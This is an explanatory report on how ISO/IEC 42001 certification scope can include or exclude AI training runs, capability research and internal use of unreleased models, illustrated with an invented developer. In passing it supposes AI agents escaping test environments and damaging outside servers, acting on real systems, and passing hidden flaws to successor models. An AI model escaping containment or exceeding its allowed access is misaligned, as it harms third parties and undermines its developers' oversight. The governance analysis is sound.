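# Training runs, research and internal use of AI models within the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 certification

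## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and which activities are in question

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, objectives, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI systems. An organisation can pay an outside firm to audit it against these requirements, and the firm issues a certificate if it passes. Several developers of large AI models hold one.

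A certificate covers only the activities inside a boundary that the organisation sets itself under clause 4.3. A company that trains large models does a lot of risky work before any customer sees the result: training, the research behind it, and its staff's use of unreleased models. The standard does not exclude this work, but clause 4.3 does not require the organisation to include it. Two similar companies can therefore hold certificates to the same standard that cover very different activities.

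### What the standard requires

A product standard sets properties that a product must have, such as the dimensions of a plug or the strength of a helmet, and a laboratory can test a sample against it. A management system standard sets requirements for the organisation behind the product, which must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, keep records, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. The most familiar example is ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, warns buyers that such a certificate does not imply that the product is superior or that the product itself has been certified. Even the assurance about the management system holds only "for the defined certification scope".

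ISO/IEC 42001 likewise governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out in a comparison with American and European rules. Two developers could set different limits on how capable a model may become before they tighten security, and both could conform if each had set its criteria, applied them and documented the result. An account of Canadian experience with the standard, published by IAF (2025), calls it "intentionally general" and recommends pairing it in higher-risk settings with sector schemes that add testable criteria, as forestry and food safety already do.

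The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, in an order common to ISO's management system standards. The headings below come from iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a preview of the standard's text. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) summarises the content in similar terms.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4 Context of the organization | Determine its role, its circumstances and the interested parties; set the scope of the AIMS |
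| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy; assign responsibility and authority |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria; plan how to assess and treat AI risks and assess impacts on people and societies; set objectives |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and documents |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
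| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and their causes; keep improving the system |

Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine objectives, by Dhiman's count. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. The list includes controls on data quality, event logs and suppliers, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one. An organisation decides which controls it needs to address its risks, so it does not have to adopt all 38, and it may add its own if the list is not sufficient.

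The organisation records those decisions in the statement of applicability (SoA), which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A note to its definition adds that the SoA must also reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the measures against them. A control can fail to cover a training run in two ways. The organisation may have left the run outside the scope, in which case the standard's requirements do not apply to the run. Or the run may be in scope while the SoA excludes the control, in which case the organisation must give a written reason, which an auditor can challenge.

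### Certification, accreditation and the three-year cycle

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies against them. Certificates come from certification bodies, outside firms such as BSI, DNV or Bureau Veritas, which audit a company's management system and give written assurance that it meets the requirements. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies and formally recognise them as competent. In the United States, ANAB runs an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. In India, the accreditation body is the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), whose assessors use a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), to review the documents of each firm that applies for accreditation.

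The developer has to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 with additional requirements for AI. The accreditation body has to meet ISO/IEC 17011. According to IAF, Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, accredited its first AIMS certification body against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then moved the firm to the final text.

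The accreditation body assesses the competence and conduct of the certification body. It may watch an audit, but it does not audit the developer itself, so the judgement about a developer's training or research rests with one firm, which the developer chose and pays. Accreditation is optional. ISO notes that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable, though a reader then lacks independent confirmation of the firm's competence. Anyone can look up an accredited certificate in the CertSearch database, which the International Accreditation Forum set up. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has since taken over the forum's role.

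A certificate typically lasts three years. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as described in a training presentation by IAS (2021), the cycle starts with a two-stage initial audit. In stage one, auditors mainly check documents and readiness, and in stage two they examine whether the management system works in practice. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third year begins a new cycle.

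An AI developer can start and finish a training run, deploy the model internally and begin the next run between two yearly audit visits. The auditors then see little of this work as it happens and must rely mostly on records and interviews. The organisation must keep the records that the standard requires for activities within the certificate's scope, but it may or may not keep records of other activities, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have no particular right to see those.

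### Three kinds of scope

The word "scope" has at least three meanings in this business, and people who talk about a certificate often slide from one to another.

The *AIMS scope* is the boundary that the organisation sets under clause 4.3. In setting it, the organisation must consider its internal and external circumstances and the relevant requirements of interested parties, and it must document the result. The *certification scope* consists of the activities, products and services that the certification body has audited and that the certificate covers. The certificate describes this scope in a sentence or paragraph called the scope statement. The *audit scope* is the extent of one audit, meaning which sites, teams and processes the auditors examine and over what period.

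Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant, trains its own models, and gives its engineers coding agents that run on a model it has not released. Its AIMS covers all three activities. The scope statement on its certificate reads "development and provision of the chat assistant". In the second year the auditors spend three days on complaints, incident records and staff training at one office. The company can truthfully say that its AI management system extends to the coding agents, yet the certificate gives a customer no assurance about them, and that year's audit looked at only a part of what the certificate does cover. (Whether "development" in that sentence takes in the training run for the underlying model is already open to argument.)

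A certification scope can be narrower than the AIMS scope but cannot sensibly be wider, because there is no management system to audit outside the AIMS scope. A developer that leaves research out of its AIMS therefore also excludes it from the certificate. If the developer includes research, it must still have that research audited and covered by the scope statement before outsiders can rely on its inclusion.

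### Training runs, research and internal use

A *training run* is the computation that produces or changes a model. Developers of large language models usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large data set. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now involve tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a model can act in a computer environment during training.

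*Capability research* means experiments intended to make models more capable, whether or not the developer releases the models involved. A team might try a new training method on twenty small models, delete them all, and keep only the method for the next large run. Such work fits awkwardly into a management system organized around products, because its lasting output is knowledge.

An *unreleased model* is one that the developer has not made available to outside customers, whether it is finished or still in training. Developers test such models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for how they behave when a task gives them a reason to break rules. They also use these models internally. *Internal use*, or internal deployment, is a developer's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code, analysing experiments or running agents that carry out long tasks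 with little supervision.

These activities overlap. An unreleased model that designs experiments for its successor is being used internally and is also doing capability research. If it writes the code for the next training run, it is contributing to training as well. A scope defined by department could include the engineering team that operates the agents but omit the research group that assigns their work.

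All of these activities can cause harm even if no model is released. A model's trained parameters are files that can be stolen as soon as training ends, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Agents in a test or an internal project can act on real systems if someone has misjudged how well they are isolated, as happened at several developers in 2026. When a model helps to build its successor, an error or hidden flaw in its work can pass into the next model before anyone outside the company has examined either one. Controls that start at release, such as information for users or the monitoring of customer complaints, come too late in all of these cases.

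Under the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, organisations can take a risk-based approach and fit the level of control to the particular use case within the scope. A developer might therefore cover a hundred small experiments with one brief assessment and keep the heavy procedures for the few runs that could produce a dangerous model. This partly addresses the concern that bringing all of this work into scope would create too much paperwork for research experiments, most of which are small and harmless. That concern is a better reason for light controls than for leaving research out.

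### The European edition and the prospect of a revision

CEN, one of Europe's regional standards bodies, approved the 2023 text as the European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in iTeh Standards' preview. The national standards organisations of 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A certificate to the 2026 European edition rests on the same requirements, including clause 4.3, as one to the 2023 international edition. Certification remains voluntary, and Dhiman stresses that it does not substitute for conformity with the EU's AI Act.

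ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear to be under revision. In June 2026, ISO's project list for SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for AI standards, showed the standard as published, with no new edition or amendment in preparation. The subcommittee had begun work on ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, and was preparing two amendments to ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary from which ISO/IEC 42001 takes its basic terms. One of these amendments deals with generative AI. On a strict reading, it would not by itself change the meaning of ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard cites the 2022 edition of the vocabulary and only the cited edition applies.

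ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) comes closest to giving a timetable for revising ISO/IEC 42001. The working group on foundational standards includes "assessment of possible revision of existing body of work" in its plans for 36 months and for five years and beyond. The plan does not single out ISO/IEC 42001, and an assessment comes before any decision to revise. A certificate issued at the end of 2026 will probably run its full three years under the current text.

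## Deciding whether an unreleased model falls under the standard

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause on unreleased models, and no new edition is in preparation. The 2023 text does cover most such models, because it applies to AI systems that an organisation develops or uses as well as to those it sells. Coverage is most doubtful for research models that nobody plans to use beyond an experiment. When a model is covered, the organisation has to determine its risk partly by its intended use, which is difficult for a general-purpose model that may barely have one before release.

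Even if the standard's requirements can apply to an unreleased model, a developer may leave that model outside its AI management system (AIMS) when it sets the system's boundary under clause 4.3.

### What counts as an AI system

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs", such as decisions and forecasts, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under this definition, the system does not have to be finished, work well or have customers. iTeh Standards' preview of the December 2025 corrected version has the same definition.

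In this vocabulary, a model is a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of, for example, a process or a body of data. The trained parameters of a language model fit that description. The AI system is the model together with the software that gives it input and uses its output.

During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters at intervals, known as checkpoints. A half-trained checkpoint stored on a disk is not an AI system, because it generates nothing. If an engineer loads it into test software and has it answer chemistry questions, the checkpoint and software together generate content for an objective that a person set, which is all the definition of an AI system requires. The same is true in reinforcement learning, where the scoring program applies the objective.

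Pretraining is harder to classify, and one could defend either answer. The model produces predictions, which the vocabulary treats as the primary output of an AI system, and engineers chose the objective. But the training software uses those predictions only to adjust the parameters.

A draft amendment on generative AI, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2025) put out for comment, would define an "AI model" as a model "used in an AI system". Under that definition, a checkpoint that nobody has ever run would be neither an AI system nor an AI model.

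The status of the checkpoint matters less than it seems for most training runs, because the vocabulary also defines a life cycle, which runs "from conception through retirement". If a developer trains a model to build a product on it, the run belongs to that product's life cycle, whatever the checkpoints are called. The checkpoint's status becomes important when the developer plans no later system.

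### Life cycle stages and roles

Three of the eight stages in ISO/IEC 22989's AI system life cycle come before deployment: inception, design and development, and verification and validation. The other five are deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

*Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024), an industry paper, describes several of these stages in a version adapted from the related standard ISO/IEC 5338. Design and development turns the requirements into a working technical solution. Verification and validation produces objective evidence that the result meets the requirements and can achieve its intended purpose. A training run fits the description of development, and tests of a new model's abilities fit at least partly under verification and validation. (They fit imperfectly, because a test for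 dangerous abilities looks for things the developer did *not* intend.)

The same paper describes deployment as making the system available "for use in its intended operational environment". That environment can be the developer's own offices, so a developer that gives its engineers a coding agent running on an unreleased model has deployed an AI system, even though no customer has seen it.

Clause 4.1 also requires the organisation to determine its roles with respect to its AI systems. The consultancy URM Consulting paraphrases the main ones as follows:

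- An *AI provider* provides products or services that use AI systems.
- An *AI producer* designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems.
- An *AI customer*, or user, uses AI products or services.

URM adds that producers are usually customers as well. The vocabulary standard subdivides the roles further. Its contents list, published by Standards Australia (2023), places the AI developer under producer and the AI evaluator under a separate role, AI partner. ISO/IEC 42001 instead lists testers and evaluators among the producers. People who test an unreleased model therefore have a recognised role in both standards.

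A developer is therefore a producer from the time it starts designing a system, and it becomes a user when its staff start using it. Of these three roles, only provider requires the developer to offer something to others. According to a note to clause 4.1, an organisation's roles can determine which requirements and controls apply and to what extent. A company that trains its own models but declares itself only a provider could leave much of its pre-release work out of the management system.

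Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, an article from the certification firm Schellman, says the scope has to reflect every role the organisation holds. Clause 4.3 is less strict, requiring the organisation to consider the matters in clause 4.1, which include its roles, when it sets the scope. Still, a developer that leaves "producer" out of its scope should expect to explain why if its auditor shares Gierl's view.

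### The case for covering unreleased models

The argument for coverage rests mainly on the word "develop". Clause 1 of the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), gives the aim of helping an organisation "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly". Clause 4.1 requires the organisation to consider the intended purpose of AI systems that it has "developed, provided or used", and the "or" means that development alone is enough.

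The drafting history gives some support for reading "develop" as distinct from bringing a product to market. A draft of clause 1 listed by iTeh Standards had only "develop or use", and the published text added "provide". If "develop" had already meant "bring to market", the addition would have been unnecessary.

A note to clause 4.1 lists the intended purpose of an AI system "to be developed or used" among the internal matters an organisation may need to address. This wording includes systems that have not yet been developed, so an organisation can begin considering a model's purpose before the training run starts.

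These clauses apply whether or not a model is sold. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, ties its obligations to placing a system on the market and using it, as Dhiman points out. ISO/IEC 42001 governs processes that include training and testing. Planning under clause 6.1.1 is meant partly to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", and clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to assess consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. The theft of an unreleased model's parameters can harm all three.

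### The case for leaving them out

The opposing argument rests on the words "products or services". Clause 1 describes the standard's users as organisations "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems", and it limits the standard's applicability in nearly the same terms. The definition of an AI system impact assessment in clause 3.24 also refers to developing "products or services". So "develop" could mean building a product, which would exclude a model that never becomes part of one. Clause 1 does refer once to developing AI systems themselves, but that sentence describes what the standard is intended to help with and imposes no duty.

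Another argument for treating some research models as outside the standard comes from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines artificial intelligence as a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI systems, and a research group can practise the discipline without having a system to manage. If the group trains twenty throwaway models to compare training methods, it is studying the methods, and the models are closer to laboratory equipment than to AI systems that need managing.

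Under Clause 6.1.1, organisations determine risk according to an AI system's domain and application context, its intended use, and the organisation's external and internal context. The first two presuppose an application, so an organisation with no application to describe cannot complete the exercise as written. If the drafters had been thinking of large training runs, they would probably have mentioned the model's capabilities or the security of its parameters.

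The argument from "products or services" is the weakest of these for any commercial developer. The condition in clause 1 applies to the organisation, not to each of its AI systems. A University of Edinburgh lecture on the standard likewise describes the clause as a statement of what the document does and who should be interested in it. A company that sells a chat assistant meets the condition, and clause 4.1 then applies to all the systems it develops. Even a laboratory that sells nothing almost certainly meets the condition, because it uses some product that contains AI.

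The comparison with laboratory equipment is persuasive for small experiments, but much less so for a research model as large as a commercial one, which is an AI system whenever someone runs it. The wording of clause 6.1.1 shows that the standard is poorly suited to work before release, but not that it is inapplicable. The poor fit also has practical consequences.

### Intended use before release

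ISO/IEC 42001 defines neither "intended purpose" nor "intended use". The missing definitions matter for a general-purpose model, though not for a system that scores loan applications. ISO/IEC 22989 defines general AI by the broad range of tasks it can handle, and the draft amendment at SIST describes a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, many tasks. Both definitions concern what a system can do, which developers often discover only by training and testing it. Dhiman also lists a "widening gap" with general-purpose and agentic AI as one of the limits of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the American risk framework.

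A developer that has to state the intended use of a model still in training could write "research only", and the resulting risk assessment will probably be short and reassuring. If the developer instead names the planned product, such as "general assistant for business customers", the assessment focuses on customers and leaves out the months before the model has any.

A better entry describes what people will do with the model during those months. For example, an organisation could write that engineers will train the model on command-line tasks inside an isolated network, that a test team will measure how well it can break into computers, and that two hundred staff will use it as a coding agent if it passes certain checks. An auditor can compare each part of that description with what happened. Clause 6.1.1 allows such an entry because it does not limit intended use to use by customers. According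 to a note to the clause, an organisation can also determine uses for a grouping of AI systems, so one entry could cover a series of checkpoints or a batch of small research models.

A model may do something nobody intended, even if its intended use is well described. ISO/IEC 22989 allows for this in principle, since it defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. A risk assessment based only on intended use would miss such behaviour.

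The entry on external and internal context helps here because it does not depend on the model having a use. Weak isolation around a test environment and a rival's interest in stealing the parameters are both facts about the developer's circumstances. A developer can base a serious assessment on such facts even if it has not decided what the model is for. However, the wording does not require this depth, so two developers with similar models could produce very different assessments that both look complete.

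### When an impact assessment is due

The organisation has to carry out AI system impact assessments as well as risk assessments. Clause 3.24 defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

Clause 6.1.4 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition first refers to consequences that can result from the "development, provision or use of AI systems". It then more narrowly requires the assessment to determine the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Suppose that an agent being trained with reinforcement learning escapes its test environment and damages another company's server. That harm is clearly a consequence of development, but it is hard to classify under deployment or intended use, and "misuse" suggests that a person is misusing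 something. A developer that wants to cover such harm should design its assessment process around the clause's opening sentence.

Clause 6.1.4 sets no impact threshold for the assessment, so a developer cannot skip it merely because it expects the impact to be small. Dhiman, however, describes the assessment as required where a system's potential impact is high.

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 differ in a small but awkward way on timing. Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur".

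A developer might schedule both assessments for January, then learn from tests in May that its latest checkpoint can find serious software flaws that earlier models missed. This change occurred without anyone proposing it. If it counts as significant, a term neither clause defines, the developer must do a new risk assessment at once. Read literally, the standard requires a new impact assessment only when someone proposes a further step, such as giving the model to staff. The drafters may not have intended this difference. A note to clause 6.1.2 lets the organisation use an impact assessment when it assesses the consequences of a risk, so a careful developer would redo both.

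Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 do not require an impact assessment before training starts. Gierl expects providers and developers to evaluate potential harm before deployment, which is sensible and may well be what an auditor looks for, but neither clause explicitly sets that deadline.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives separate guidance on when to carry out an assessment and at what stages of the life cycle, with one clause on timing and another on monitoring and review. Its guidance on timing therefore covers the whole life cycle and isn't restricted to systems already on the market. It also covers a system's "foreseeable applications", a wider term than intended use, and its outline for the written assessment has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses and model development. A developer could fill in most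 of that outline for a general-purpose model before release.

However, ISO/IEC 42005 does not add requirements to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 lists only ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, meaning a document whose content can form part of its requirements. A developer can therefore disregard the advice on timing in ISO/IEC 42005 and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Four cases

Under the clauses, whether an unreleased model falls under the standard depends on the kind of work. The ratings below assume a company that sells at least one AI product, so clause 1 applies to it.

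| Case | Stage and role | How strongly the text covers it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a model already on sale | Operation or re-evaluation, with new development; producer and provider | Very strongly | The system exists and has a known use. A substantial change to the model calls for a new risk assessment under clause 8.2. |
| Training of its successor | Design and development; producer | Strongly | The developer plans a product, and the note to clause 4.1 includes systems "to be developed". The intended use is still a forecast. |
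| Research model never meant for release | Design and development, with perhaps no later stage; producer | Weakly, or moderately for a large model | "Developed" in clause 4.1 covers it if it is an AI system. It has no product, no deployment and little intended use beyond the experiment. |
| Unreleased model used by staff | Deployment and operation; producer and user | Very strongly | The organisation both develops and uses the system. It knows the actual use and who is affected. |

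The case for including the successor is slightly weaker than for the model on sale, because replacing a model can be treated as part of the old life cycle or as the start of a new one. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) counts replacing a model with an advanced version as maintenance in its own proposed life cycle. According to the paper, ISO/IEC 22989 puts such replacement in the retirement stage. If the old system is being retired, the new model arguably starts its own life cycle, and the developer cannot simply reuse the old assessments as if the training run were routine maintenance. The same reasoning can help a developer that wants less scrutiny. If its documents name only the old model, it can argue that the successor is a different system that has not yet entered the AIMS.

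The standard covers AI systems used only by staff as well as it covers products on the market. Clause 4.1 includes AI systems "used by the organization" and does not require them to be products. An in-house agent that writes code for two hundred engineers is also a service to them in the ordinary sense, and a note to the standard's definition of "process" leaves it to context whether a result is an output, a product or a service. URM includes employees among the possible AI subjects, the people an AI system affects, so an impact assessment has someone to consider even if the agent affects nothing outside the company.

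The research model is the only one of the four for which a developer could reasonably argue that the standard does not apply. ISO/IEC 42001 has no research exemption of the kind found in some AI laws, so the developer would have to argue that there is no product and that the model is not in real use. Both can change quickly. If the team uses the results to design the next commercial model, the experiment starts to look like an early stage of that model's life cycle. If colleagues start using the research model to write code, it belongs in the last row of the table from that day, even if the developer has not released it or trained it further.

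## Drawing the boundary and writing the scope statement

A developer chooses the boundary of its AI management system (AIMS) under Clause 4.3, which sets no minimum scope and does not mention training, research or internal use.

The example of Wexcombe, an invented developer, shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Wexcombe has 2,000 staff, trains its own language models, and sells a chat assistant and a programming interface (API) through which other companies use the same model.

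| Unit | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 620 | Build and support the assistant and the API |
| Training and research | 540 | 240 train models, 90 test them, 210 do capability research |
| Infrastructure | 380 | 130 run the customer services, 250 run the training clusters and security |
| Other units | 460 | Sales, legal, finance, personnel |

About 1,100 of the engineers and researchers also use a coding agent that runs on a model Wexcombe has not released.

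### From a list of activities to a documented scope

Clauses 4.1 to 4.3 supply most of the procedure. In a practical order, the steps are:

1. List the AI activities. No clause asks for an inventory as such, but the organisation cannot consider the purpose of its AI systems, as clause 4.1 requires, without knowing what they are. Wexcombe's list has to include the experiments and the coding agent as well as the assistant.
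2. Determine the organisation's roles. Wexcombe is a provider of the assistant, a producer of all its models and a user of the coding agent.
3. List the external and internal issues (clause 4.1). The notes suggest legal requirements, regulators' decisions, competition, contracts and governance. Wexcombe would add the possible theft of model parameters and the weak points in its test environments.
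4. List the interested parties and their requirements (clause 4.2). An interested party can be anyone who affects a decision or activity, is affected by it, or merely "perceive[s] itself to be affected". The organisation determines which parties and requirements are relevant.
5. Choose the boundary (clause 4.3).
6. Document it.

*Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, begins with roles and then turns to systems, including third-party tools and systems still in development or testing. The order of the first two steps hardly matters if the list covers the whole company. Setting the boundary late matters more, because a company that sets it first will usually go on to list issues and interested parties that support it.

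### How little "consider" demands

Under clauses 4.1 and 4.2, the organisation "shall determine" its issues and the requirements of interested parties, but under clause 4.3 it need only "consider" them when it sets the scope. If Wexcombe records the theft of parameters as an issue, discusses it and then draws the boundary around its chat assistant, it has still considered the issue as clause 4.3 requires.

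Clause 4.3 also requires the organisation to document only the scope, without its reasons. This has an odd result: Wexcombe must justify the exclusion of a single control in its statement of applicability (SoA), but it can leave out an entire training run without writing down a reason. (An auditor may well ask for one.)

Comparable standards are stricter about scope. ISO's *Environmental management systems*, the final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, lists five inputs to the scope: issues; obligations; the organisation's units and physical boundaries; its activities, products and services; and its ability to control or influence them over their life cycle. The management system must cover everything the organisation does within the scope. The organisation must also make the scope available to interested parties, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to show the scope to anyone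 outside. The certification body DQS says that under ISO 14001 an organisation may not use the scope to exclude adverse environmental aspects or to avoid binding obligations. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 has no similar rule to stop a developer from excluding training on the grounds that it is risky.

Organisations setting a scope under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, must also consider interfaces and dependencies, according to 27kay's practitioner's guide *ISO 27001 Clause 4.3*. These are the points where work inside the boundary relies on work outside it. At Wexcombe, the most important is the handover of a trained model to the product unit. A developer certified to both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 may already have analysed that handover for its security scope and could reuse the work.

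Legal duties affect the scope through two clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. The notes to clause 4.1 list applicable legal requirements among the external issues, and a regulator is an obvious interested party under clause 4.2. Suppose a law obliges Wexcombe to report serious incidents that occur during internal use. Wexcombe has to identify that duty if it is relevant to the AIMS. But clause 4.2 also lets it determine which requirements it will address through the AIMS, so it could leave this one to its legal department and keep internal use out of scope. The law would still bind Wexcombe, but the certification body would have no reason to check how Wexcombe complies.

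### When "organization" means part of a company

A partial scope narrows the meaning of two defined terms. Under a note to clause 3.1, if the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part within the scope of the AIMS. Under a note to clause 3.3, "top management" then means the people who direct and control that part.

This is sensible for many companies. A bank with a thirty-person AI team should be able to certify the team without asking the chair of the bank to run the team's management reviews.

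Now suppose Wexcombe draws the boundary around its product unit and the 130 infrastructure staff who run the customer services, 750 people in all. Every requirement that begins "The organization shall" then applies to those 750. The head of product can serve as top management, adopting the AI policy, providing the resources and reviewing the results. The research director has no duties under the standard, and the chief executive may have none either. The head of product can assign people and money within the product unit but cannot delay a training run.

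The developer's role changes too. Clause 4.1 concerns AI systems that "the organization" has developed, and these 750 people did not train the model, so they can truthfully describe themselves as providers of a model that someone else produced. An auditor who insists that the scope reflect every role the organisation holds, as Gierl does, would find none missing, because the producer is now outside the organisation.

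The training and research unit then becomes something like a supplier to the product unit. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 lists the management of suppliers and others who "provide or develop AI systems for the organization" among the crucial processes. The product unit should therefore question its colleagues as it would an outside vendor, about the data they used, their test results and the problems that remain. This allows some oversight of training under a narrow scope, but not much, because the head of product can hardly refuse the company's own model the way a customer can drop a vendor. The product unit also has no reason to ask about models it will never receive.

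The text is also circular, because the organisation must consider its issues before it sets the scope, but the scope determines what counts as the organisation. The sensible reading is that the whole company carries out the first four steps before deciding which part to certify, although this is not explicit in Clause 4.3. Read literally, the text would allow the product unit to consider only its own issues and conclude that theft of an unreleased model is someone else's responsibility.

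### Three scope statements for one developer

Sensiba offers two sample scope statements for an invented company. Both describe it as an AI provider, name one product, and cover the deployment, monitoring, and continuous improvement of AI models. Neither mentions design or training. That wording suits a firm that builds its product on another company's model. If Wexcombe copied it, its scope statement would omit the work of its 540 training and research staff.

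Wexcombe could choose any of these:

| Scope | Statement on the certificate | Staff in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Services | "Deployment, monitoring and support of the Wexcombe Assistant and the Wexcombe API." | 750 |
| Life cycle | "Design, training, testing, supply to customers and retirement of the Wexcombe family of language models, including versions not yet released, and of the services built on them." | 1,330 |
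| Company-wide | "All activities by which Wexcombe develops, provides or uses AI systems, including training runs, capability research and internal use of unreleased models." | 2,000 |

The life-cycle scope adds the 330 people who train and test models and the other 250 infrastructure staff. It leaves out the 210 capability researchers and the 460 people in other units.

| Activity | Services | Life cycle | Company-wide |
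|---|---|---|---|
| Handling complaints about the assistant | In | In | In |
| Monitoring customers' use for abuse | In | In | In |
| Further training of the model on sale | Out | In | In |
| Pretraining the next model in the family | Out | In | In |
| Reinforcement learning with software tools for the next model | Out | In | In |
| Testing the next model for dangerous abilities | Out | In | In |
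| Storing and protecting its parameters before release | Out | In | In |
| Small experiments with throwaway models | Out | Out | In |
| Training a large research model never meant for release | Out | Out | In |
| Staff's use of the unreleased coding agent | Out | Out | In |

Several of these marks depend on a word or two in the scope statement. Further training of the model on sale is outside the services scope because the statement lists only deployment, monitoring and support. If the statement also included Sensiba's phrase "continuous improvement", Wexcombe could argue that further training was in scope.

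The phrase "supply to customers" excludes the coding agent from the life-cycle scope. If the statement said "deployment and operation" instead, it would probably include internal use, since a developer can deploy a system in its own offices. Most of the engineers who use the agent work in units within that scope, so anyone who looked only at the list of departments would think their use was covered too.

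The large research model is the most worrying exclusion from the life-cycle scope. It could be as capable as anything Wexcombe sells, and it is excluded only because it does not belong to the named family. Wexcombe could include it by defining the covered models by their characteristics instead of by brand, for example "all language models trained above a stated amount of computation". This wording would still exclude small experiments.

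### Partial scopes under older standards

Partial scopes are common in information security certification. In *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*, Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021) surveyed 125 German companies that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in early 2020. Of these, 54 had certified the full organisation, 61 only their IT and 10 some other part, so 57% had a partial scope. The share was almost the same in information and communications technology (41 of 73 companies) as in other sectors (30 of 52).

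The sample probably understates how common partial scopes are among companies of Wexcombe's size. Of the 125 companies, 52 had fewer than fifty employees, and a small firm has little to leave out of its scope. Only 13 had more than a thousand employees. The response rate was also just 15.5%.

Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, notes that ISO 9001 certificates for quality management often cover the entire organisation, while companies often seek ISO/IEC 27001 certification for the IT department or the data centre alone. The narrower scope makes sense because much of the information a company needs to protect sits in its IT systems. The same reasoning leads to a different boundary at an AI developer, where a scope based on risk would begin with training and research, which the services scope leaves out.

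An organisation can also certify a wide scope but do little to put the standard into practice. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) compared beliefs about the environmental standard with actual practice in nine certified organisations, and found that the pressure to adopt it had not made them more alike. A 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann, summarised by Ferron Vilchez (2016), found that firms that adopted ISO 14001 but put little time or money into maintaining their systems did not have significantly different environmental performance from firms that had not adopted it.

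This research concerns weak implementation, which is a separate problem from narrow scope. A careful reader can see from a certificate that its scope is narrow, but not whether the company works hard at its management system or barely tries. If Wexcombe chose the company-wide scope and then had a compliance team fill in forms that no researcher read, the resulting system could be less useful than a well-run one with the services scope.

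### Reasons for a narrow or a wide scope

Customer demand is a strong reason to certify, and it mostly favours a scope built around products. When Mirtsch and colleagues asked companies to rate their motives from 1 to 5, those in information and communications technology rated customer demand highest, at 4.37. ISOQAR's *How to determine the scope of your ISO 27001 certification* advises companies that tender for contracts to make sure the scope covers the areas relevant to the contract. A hospital that buys the Wexcombe Assistant, for example, wants to know who monitors it and who answers complaints.

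The hospital also depends on how Wexcombe trained and tested the model, so a well-informed customer has reason to ask for the life-cycle scope. Customers have much less reason to ask about throwaway experiments or the coding agent. The people those activities could harm, such as the owner of a server that an agent breaks into, may have no contract with Wexcombe. If Wexcombe lets customers decide the scope, it will probably never reach the company-wide one.

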